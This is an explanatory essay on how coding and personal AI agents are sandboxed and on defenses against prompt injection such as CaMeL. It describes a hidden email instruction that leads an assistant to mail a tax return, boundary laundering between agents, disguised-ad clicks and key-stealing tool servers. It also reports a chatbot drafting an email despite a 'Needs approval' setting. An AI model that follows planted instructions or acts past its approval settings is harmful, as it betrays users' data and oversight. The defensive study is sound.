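By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a command can read files and make changes inside the workspace, the folder where the user is working. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access is off unless the user turns it on. Any program the command starts has the same limits. If a command needs more access, Codex shows an approval prompt.

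Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval to connect to a new domain. The sandbox works on Windows only if Claude Code runs inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, also requires users to enable its sandbox.

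On a Mac, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, Apple's older sandbox. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also describes ways to confine the whole of Claude Code:

| Setup | What enforces the limits | On by default | Confines local tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex commands | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or separate Windows accounts | Yes | OpenAI's *Sandbox* doesn't say |
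| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | No | No |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | No | Yes |
| Claude Code in a container | Docker or similar software | No | Yes |
| Claude Code in a virtual machine | A separate operating system | No | Yes |
| Claude Code cloud session | A virtual machine that Anthropic runs | Yes | Yes |

A virtual machine provides the strongest separation between the agent and the user's computer because it has its own kernel. A container shares the host computer's kernel, so a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can defeat it. Any of these sandboxes can fail if an attacker finds a flaw in the software that enforces it.

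Claude Code's shell sandbox can also fail to start if a required component is missing. Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has set it to exit instead. An iPhone doesn't run third-party apps without a container.

By default, neither agent restricts file reading nearly as tightly as a phone does. Codex can read files almost anywhere, and Claude Code users have to add a rule to keep sandboxed commands out of the rest of their home directory. This makes the network limits essential. Anthropic says that without them, a compromised agent could send out the user's server keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and get network access.

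Even then, whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's documentation warns that isolation doesn't change this.

### Separate Windows accounts for Codex

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run all of them without restrictions.

Wiesen considered three existing Windows features for sandboxing Codex. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent's needs aren't. Windows Sandbox would have kept Codex away from the user's real project, and it isn't included in Windows Home. Running Codex at a low integrity level would have required marking the project as low integrity too, which would have let every other low-integrity process change it.

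OpenAI's first prototype ran commands under the user's own account with a restricted version of the token Windows uses to decide what a process may do. Windows let a command change a file only if both the user and a separate sandbox identity had permission. OpenAI gave that identity write access only to the workspace and any other folders the user had chosen.

The prototype's network limits were much weaker. They were mainly settings that routed traffic from Git and other tools to an address where nothing was listening. A program that ignored the settings could still connect, so Wiesen calls this protection "advisory".

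Windows Firewall could block the connections by user account but not by restricted token, so OpenAI created two accounts: `CodexSandboxOffline`, which the firewall blocks from the internet, and `CodexSandboxOnline`, which it doesn't block. An administrator has to approve the setup, but Codex can then run without administrator rights.

These accounts resemble Android's user IDs, but OpenAI's setup program gives them permission to read the user's profile folder, which a new Windows account normally can't do. OpenAI wanted Codex to have the same read access as the user. A malicious build script can therefore still read the programmer's server key, though the firewall stops it from sending the key out when it runs under the offline account.

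The accounts also belong to Codex as a whole. They separate its commands from the user but don't separate one tool from another.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't confine its local tool servers or its hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points). Both run with the user's full access. The built-in tools for reading and editing files are also outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks shell commands from reading a file, Claude Code's Read tool may still be able to open it.

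A user can close these gaps by running all of Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still a beta research preview. The runtime can also wrap a single tool server. But if a sandboxed session can change Claude Code's settings files, it may add a tool server that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts, so the user also has to block changes to those files.

OpenAI requires approval for a tool call if the tool's own description marks it as destructive. This helps when an honest server offers a dangerous function, such as deleting a database, but a malicious server can leave out the mark.

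Remote tool servers run on someone else's computer, so a sandbox on the user's machine can't confine them. In its service for hosted agents, OpenAI connects to some tool servers from the customer's environment and to others from its own service. A customer's firewall can restrict only the first kind of connection.

### Matching the phone's parts to an agent's

Phones suggest a more precise design than one sandbox around an agent and all its tools:

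| On a phone | For an agent | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user ID for each app | A separate identity for each tool | Codex's Windows accounts, which all its commands share |
| The app container | The workspace | The folders in which Codex and Claude Code allow writes |
| An entitlement | A signed manifest of what a tool may use | AgentBound's manifests |
| The system picker | Access to only the files the user names | The folders and addresses a user approves in AgentBound |

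Separate identities matter because a single sandbox around all the tools leaves them exposed to one another. If a weather server and a database server share a container, the container may keep them from damaging the rest of the computer, but the weather server may still be able to read the database password. Apple had the same problem when it moved the iPhone's apps from root to a shared account.

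An agent's workspace is a poor match for an app container because it holds the user's work, all of which the agent can delete or damage without leaving the sandbox. An iPhone app's container mostly holds that app's own data, so a malicious app can't do much harm there.

A manifest lists what a tool needs before the tool runs, as entitlements do for an iPhone app. If the developer signed the manifest, no one else could add to the list. But Apple also decides which entitlements each developer may use. A tool server's developer could request every permission in a signed manifest, so someone would still have to review or refuse the request.

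A user who asks an agent to summarize `report.pdf` has already chosen a file. The runtime could open that file and pass it to the tool, much as a Unix shell does for `cat < report.pdf`, and the tool would need no other file access. This works less well for a request to fix a failing test, because the user doesn't yet know which files the agent will need.

### A weather tool with one address and no files

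AgentBound puts much of this design into practice. Suppose someone installs a weather server that needs to contact one website and doesn't need any of the user's files. A simplified manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Looks up weather forecasts",
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.network.client"],
  "allowed_host": "api.weather.example"
}
```

Before the server runs, AgentBound does the following:

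1. It asks the user to approve access to `api.weather.example`.
2. It creates a container without any of the user's files and installs the server there.
3. It looks up the website's numerical addresses and sets the container's firewall to allow only those.
4. It starts the server.

The server can now fetch a forecast. It can't read the user's server key, because the container doesn't hold the file, and it can't send data to another address, because the firewall blocks the connection. Android's INTERNET permission is much looser, since it lets the photo editor contact any address.

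The server can still send the approved website anything it receives from the agent, including the user's location. It can also return a false forecast or text containing a prompt injection. AgentBound turns on the firewall only after downloading the server, so code that runs during installation can contact any address, though it won't find the user's files in the container.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound against a real malicious weather server that secretly switched to a different address, and AgentBound blocked it. The container added 89 milliseconds to the server's startup on a Mac and 236 milliseconds on a Linux machine.

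### How well AgentBound chose and enforced permissions

The researchers based their list of permissions partly on Android's. They found 16 uses for agents in published papers and matched each to the Android permissions it would need. They then compared the result with the Mac's privacy permissions, dropped permissions for phone hardware such as body sensors, and added desktop ones such as running commands.

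Their test set came from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000 tool servers. They chose the 300 with the most GitHub stars and managed to download 296. An AI model read each server's code and wrote five draft manifests, which a second model merged into one. By this analysis, 83 percent of the servers needed to make network connections, 74 percent to read files and 49 percent to write them. The weather server's lack of file access is therefore unusual.

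Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 percent of the manifests were accurate, based on replies from the servers' developers. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters didn't respond. The percentages in the paper work out to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion. Leaving out the last four, 17 of 21 is about 81 percent. With so few replies, the true accuracy could be quite different.

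Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The model's manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4 percent. But most servers don't need most permissions, so many of these decisions were easy. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. A missing permission usually breaks a feature, while an unnecessary one gives the server too much access. The paper attributes most of the errors to missing permissions, though its precision and recall figures suggest that unnecessary ones were more common.

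AgentBound's security test included a direct comparison with and without a sandbox. The researchers wrote a server that tried to steal a private key:

- without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it away;
- with only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it;
- with files restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

In a test of four malicious or vulnerable servers from a public collection, including the weather server, AgentBound blocked two. One of the other two contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, an attack that needed no forbidden access. The other was open to a database attack that used access the server legitimately needed. In a separate set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped all the attacks on six, some on one and none on three.

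These results depend on the manifest and the user's answers being right. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for the attack tests, and one tester approved the permissions. In everyday use, AgentBound asks for consent again whenever a server needs a different folder, so it could bring back many of the prompts it was meant to make less important.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Across the five servers timed, the sandbox added about 90 to 430 milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond to the average operation after that. An agent usually starts a tool server once and then spends far longer waiting for the language model.

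### Four personal agents under attack

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested agents that act as general assistants, with access to files, messages and online accounts. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Users can extend these agents with skills, which are instructions and sometimes programs that other people publish.

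The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent and skipped those that didn't apply. Five were attacks that a sandbox should stop, such as stealing passwords or changing the agent's own program:

| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Sandbox-related attacks that worked | Other attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | Around individual tools | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 |
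| Nanobot | On, though off by default | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

OpenClaw and NemoClaw offer the best comparison because NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls, which include filtering network traffic and keeping credentials away from the agent. The container and those controls stopped four of the five sandbox-related attacks but only one of the other eleven. Because NemoClaw combines these protections, the container wasn't solely responsible for the attacks it stopped.

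Most of the remaining attacks took place inside the sandbox. In all four agents, one user could steal another's conversations, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to outsiders. Phones avoid the first problem by giving each person on a device separate user IDs. Pirch and colleagues suggest a similar separation for agents, in which each tool receives only the data it needs.

IronClaw's sandboxing also has a gap around tool servers. It runs its own tools in a sandbox with a list of permitted addresses, but not the tools it calls through an MCP server. A weather tool could therefore be confined or not, depending on how its developer connected it.

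Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They chose attacks to test particular defenses, so the table doesn't measure how often users of these agents would be attacked.

### Who decides, and what enforces the decision

A permission setting protects people only if something reliably enforces it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Roesner earlier helped propose the camera buttons that only a phone's operating system could control.

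Twelve of the systems tried to reduce users' work, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language. Eleven expressed their rules precisely and formally. Twelve enforced the rules without relying on an AI model's judgment, although three of these did so by asking the user. No system fully achieved all three aims, and none came with a proof that its enforcement worked correctly.

The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents mostly relied on frequent prompts or on an AI model that reviewed actions for the user. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. They could not set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controlled. Codex had a clearer setting for AI review, which was off by default.

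Permissions were also often hard to revoke. The researchers found no way to withdraw folder access from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, within the same session. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, as phone owners can in their settings. The researchers couldn't inspect the products' code, and the companies may have changed the products since.

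An AI reviewer is closer to an approval prompt than to a sandbox. It decides whether an action should run, but it doesn't limit what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation and recommends adding isolation for unattended work in auto mode.

### Fewer prompts and larger approvals

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. OpenAI says in its documentation that its sandbox reduces approval fatigue, but gives no figure. Both companies are describing their own products, but a reduction is plausible because both products can run routine commands in the sandbox without asking. Other users may see a larger or smaller reduction than Anthropic did, depending on how often their work requires access outside the sandbox.

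The prompts that remain can have greater consequences. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. Approving that request gives the command the user's full access, even if it needed only one more folder. User Account Control prompts have the same weakness. If the user has already allowed all commands of that type, the same rule approves the unsandboxed attempt and no prompt appears.

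Users can turn off the unsandboxed retry and instead allow the folder or internet address that a command needs. This is closer to how a phone widens an app's access, but users have to know which folder or address to allow.

The laboratory tests by Bühler and by Pirch don't show how many real incidents sandboxes prevent. Anthropic compared harm in real sessions, but it compared manual approval with auto mode, not sandboxed with unsandboxed work. Within the company, OpenAI logs how often the network sandbox blocks Codex or triggers a prompt. Using those logs to estimate how much harm the sandbox prevents would require distinguishing blocked attacks from blocked ordinary downloads.

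## Where the phone comparison fails for agents acting for a user

A weather tool doesn't need the user's files, so AgentBound could run it in a container that held none. An assistant that handles someone's correspondence can't work in such a container, because to answer a message about a meeting it has to read the mail, check the calendar and perhaps attach a document. People want such an assistant because it combines these tasks.

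Phone apps rarely need each other's data. A photo editor doesn't need a banking app's database, so the kernel can refuse every attempt to open it without blocking legitimate work. No equally simple rule exists for an assistant's access to mail and documents, because legitimate tasks and data theft use the same access.

### One hostile message

Suppose a user connects an assistant to a mail account, a calendar and a documents folder, and then types, "Answer today's message about Friday's meeting." The sender is a stranger posing as one of the organizers, who asks what time the meeting starts. Further down, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added an instruction to attach the user's latest tax return to the reply. The assistant follows it:

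| Operation | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|
| Fetch today's mail | The user connected the account, and the mail provider accepts the assistant's credential |
| Pass the message to the language model | The assistant needs the model to read anything |
| Look up Friday in the calendar | The user connected the calendar |
| Find and open the tax return | The user shared the documents folder |
| Connect to the mail provider | The provider is on the sandbox's list of approved addresses |
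| Send the reply with the attachment | The credential covers sending mail |

The operating system makes the correct decision every time. No process exceeds its limits or exploits a flaw, so there is nothing for an update to fix. Even a perfect sandbox around the assistant would permit all six operations.

A user who answers the same message by hand on a phone chooses a file in the system picker, chooses a recipient and presses Send, so the user's own taps determine which file goes to which person. When an assistant answers instead, it makes those choices, and the sandbox has no record of whether the user or the stranger who sent the message prompted them.

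### How a message becomes an instruction

A stranger can trick an agent with a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads and then followed by the agent as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in something like an email or a web page rather than in the user's own request.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as one sequence of text. Pirch and colleagues compare this with an old problem in computer memory, which holds both programs and data. Processors can mark part of the memory as data and refuse to run it as code, but language models have no reliable equivalent. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text in the same context, where one tool's output could influence how the agent used the next.

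Models can learn to resist prompt injections, but unlike a sandbox's rule, that resistance can fail when an attacker finds better wording. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1 percent of injections worked on GPT-4.1 without any added defense, but none of 949 worked on the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. They cite a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks to each model and eventually got through to every leading model tested.

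### Hardy's compiler

The assistant in the mail example is a confused deputy, because the stranger tricks it into using the user's authority. Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records.

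Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe later, when the compiler received the extra permission. Checking file names wouldn't have been a good fix, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, and some users might have had good reasons to write to that directory. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and no way to specify which one it was using.

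Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user give the compiler a capability for the output file, much as a phone user gives an app a single photo through the system picker. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

The same principle would stop the stranger, who has no right to the tax return, if the assistant could handle each request using only the authority of the person who made it. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output. But a language model decides what to do from a mixture of the user's words and the stranger's, and an ordinary runtime doesn't record whose request an action serves.

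*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, a later theoretical paper by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. For the mail example, that question is more useful than whether the assistant may open a file.

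### Other ways an agent differs from an app

An app's purpose seldom changes after its developer signs it, so a fixed list of entitlements can suit it. An assistant might answer mail, book a flight and file expenses in one morning, and each task needs different access. The right limits also vary between people. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share passport details.

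Agents also write and download code as they work. If an assistant writes a script to sort some invoices, nobody reviews or signs the script before it runs. Pirch and colleagues tested a malicious skill that downloaded more code and ran it immediately. The attack worked on three of the four agents, and the test didn't apply to the fourth. Running new code this way undermines app review and code signing, which need a finished program to examine. The sandbox still applies, because a kernel can limit an unknown script just as Android limits an unreviewed app.

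Much of what an assistant can do involves accounts on other companies' servers. The kernel on the user's laptop handles an encrypted connection to the mail provider whether the assistant reads one message or deletes ten years of them. Only the provider can distinguish these actions, and it mainly checks the credential, which is valid because the user issued it.

Finally, an approved connection can carry data that nobody meant to send. If the assistant couldn't attach the tax return, it could copy the figures into the reply, a calendar invitation or a web search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, a proposed operating system for agents, list subtler channels, such as the timing of requests, the length of a message or the choice between two equally good summaries. They expect designers to narrow these channels but not to close them all. Phone sandboxes have the same weakness,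 but a photo editor usually has much less information to leak.

### Narrower credentials

One possible defense is to give the assistant a credential with fewer permissions. If it could read mail but not send it, the attack would fail at the last step, but the user would have to send every answer. A credential that allowed replies only to people who had written first would let the assistant finish the task, but it would also let the assistant send the tax return to the stranger, who had written first.

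Making the credential expire after ten minutes wouldn't help against this attack, which takes seconds, though it would limit what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach isn't enough either. NemoClaw did this, yet Pirch and colleagues could still make it send unauthorized messages, because an attacker can get the agent to use a credential without stealing it.

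Withholding the documents folder would work better, because the assistant needs only the mail and the calendar to answer a question about Friday's meeting. The runtime would have to make that decision from the user's request, before the assistant read the stranger's message. But if the user had typed, "Send them the document they're asking for," the assistant would have needed the folder, and the stranger could legitimately have specified which file to send.

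### A planner that never reads the mail

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models. One plans the work and can use tools, but it reads only trusted instructions. The other reads untrusted material and can't use tools.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, puts this idea into practice. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025. The planning model writes a complete program before either model reads the stranger's message. For the question about Friday, a simplified program might be:

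```
message  = read_mail("Friday's meeting")
question = reader_model("What does the sender ask?", message)
events   = read_calendar("Friday")
answer   = reader_model("Answer from these events", question, events)
send_reply(message.sender, answer)
```

No line opens the documents folder, and nothing the stranger writes can add one. The tax return is safe.

The hidden text could still make the reading model list all of Friday's calendar events, including a doctor's appointment, and the program would send the list. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that separating the models may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data in an action, even when the action itself is the right one.

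CaMeL therefore adds a second protection. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy. A policy could, for example, forbid sending anything derived from private data to someone not allowed to read that data.

This would keep the doctor's appointment private, but it could also block a legitimate reply giving the meeting time. The meeting time and the appointment both came from Friday's calendar, and an answer derived from all of Friday's events would carry the restrictions on each of them. To avoid that, the program would have to select the meeting first and pass only that event to the reading model.

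If the user asks the assistant to send whatever document the sender wants, the planner has to write a program in which the message determines the file. A stranger who sends the message can then choose the tax return without changing the program, and only the policy can block the transfer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case from a test of CaMeL without its policies. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out instructions for each available tool, which gave whoever wrote the file the control that CaMeL was supposed to withhold.

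### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's drawbacks in its original tests as comparatively modest. In several later tests, CaMeL blocked attacks very well but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its agent defense with a competing one, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

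An assistant can avoid an attack by failing to do the user's task, and *MetaPermit* (2026) suggests that much of CaMeL's success came about this way. In 5,581 test runs, CaMeL avoided the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of those (84 percent), it stopped after at most two tool calls, often having only displayed a bill or a list of emails.

Both papers promote defenses that compete with CaMeL, and each tested CaMeL in a setup its designers hadn't chosen, so the results may understate what it can do. But Garby and colleagues found the same trade-off. CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but it became much less useful. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models tested.

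CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, which they divided among several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures leave out any tasks that a policy would have blocked.

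Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to finish its plan before any tool returned results. If the sender asked two questions and the plan covered only one, the assistant couldn't add a step. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner would never receive an example.

CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The paper also criticizes AgentDojo because some of its attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of a bill. No defense could make those tasks possible to complete, so the results for ordinary tasks better show how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks.

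Some gaps remain even when CaMeL works as designed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt and is still exposed to manipulated output and side channels. If the user copied the stranger's whole message into the request, the planner would treat the hidden text as the user's own words. Michael and Roesner add that CaMeL's policies are part of its design and that nobody has yet extended it to support different policies for different users. One user may want tax returns sent to the accountant automatically, while another may want to approve each one.

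### When protected agents work together

A system of several agents can fail even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The coordinator's planner never read that instruction, but its program inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so the agent sent the Slack message and the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became trusted by passing from one agent to another.

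Multi-CaMeL sends outside data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. In tests of five models with 949 attacks each, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Adding the channel only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed.

Android's Binder has a related protection, since the kernel attaches the sender's user ID to every message. But the ID identifies only the app that sent the message, so it wouldn't show that part of the text came from a stranger.

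### Checking what an action means

Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, want the operating system to check an agent's actions against its task. In their design, AgenticOS, an agent couldn't open files or network connections directly. It could call only functions that have a defined meaning, such as `ReadDeclaredDoc` or `SendMessage`, and are listed in a manifest for the task. A gateway outside the agent would hold the passwords and send the messages.

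For the question about Friday, the manifest would list the mail conversation and the calendar, so the assistant would have no function that could open the tax return. If the task involved documents, the system would label each one and could block it from leaving or ask the user first. Zhao and colleagues recognize that permitted steps can add up to a leak, as when an agent fetches data, summarizes it and uploads the summary. AgenticOS would therefore examine the whole path the data takes.

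The design depends on manifests coming from a trusted source, but few people will list the permitted documents and recipients each time they want help with their mail. If the assistant writes the manifest after reading the message, the stranger who sent it can influence the manifest. According to the proposal itself, no analysis can determine the purpose of every possible program, and existing software would need changes to run inside the agent's environment.

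AgenticOS is still a concept, and Zhao and colleagues report no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how many tasks it would obstruct. It would also rely on human approval for risky actions such as sending email. The prompt could at least name the tax return and the stranger's address, but people in Yan's experiment often approved excessive actions even when the prompts described them plainly.

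### Assistants that operate other phone apps

An assistant on a phone can't open another app's private files, but it may be able to use the app as its owner would, by reading the screen and tapping. Banking malware does this through accessibility services. In the mail example, the assistant would read the message in the mail app, attach the tax return through the system picker and press Send. Each app would stay within its own sandbox, and the picker would treat the assistant's tap as the owner's choice.

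ByteDance tried this approach in December 2025 with a preview of its Doubao assistant, which could carry out tasks in other companies' apps on a ZTE phone. Users soon reported problems with WeChat on the phone, and ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. Under Android's rule of multi-party consent, the owner and the phone's maker had agreed, but the apps' developers hadn't. The developers may have been concerned about revenue as well as security, because an assistant that shops for someone can skip the advertising that apps depend on.

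Controlling an app through its screen also makes the assistant harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a function for sending email has a clear meaning, while a click at a certain position might log in, delete data or open a malicious site. Whether a policy should allow the click depends on what is on the screen, which an attacker may partly control.

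An adaptation of CaMeL for agents that operate desktop applications required the planner to prepare for every screen the agent might encounter. Its average program grew from about 5 tool calls on AgentDojo to 41, and from about 4 branches to 40. The adapted system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, though it improved some smaller ones. These were desktop tasks, so the loss on phones could be different.

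Isolating the planner stopped attackers from adding new actions, but they could still influence which of the actions already in its program the agent took. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code didn't reliably prevent this, because an attacker can put the false notice in the code too.

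Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let developers offer functions that an assistant can call by name, so the assistant doesn't have to interpret a screen and developers have some control over what it can do. A mail app could offer one function for drafting a reply and another for sending it, and the phone could require the owner to press Send. The stranger's hidden text might still get the assistant to attach the tax return to the draft, and the owner would have to notice the attachment before sending.
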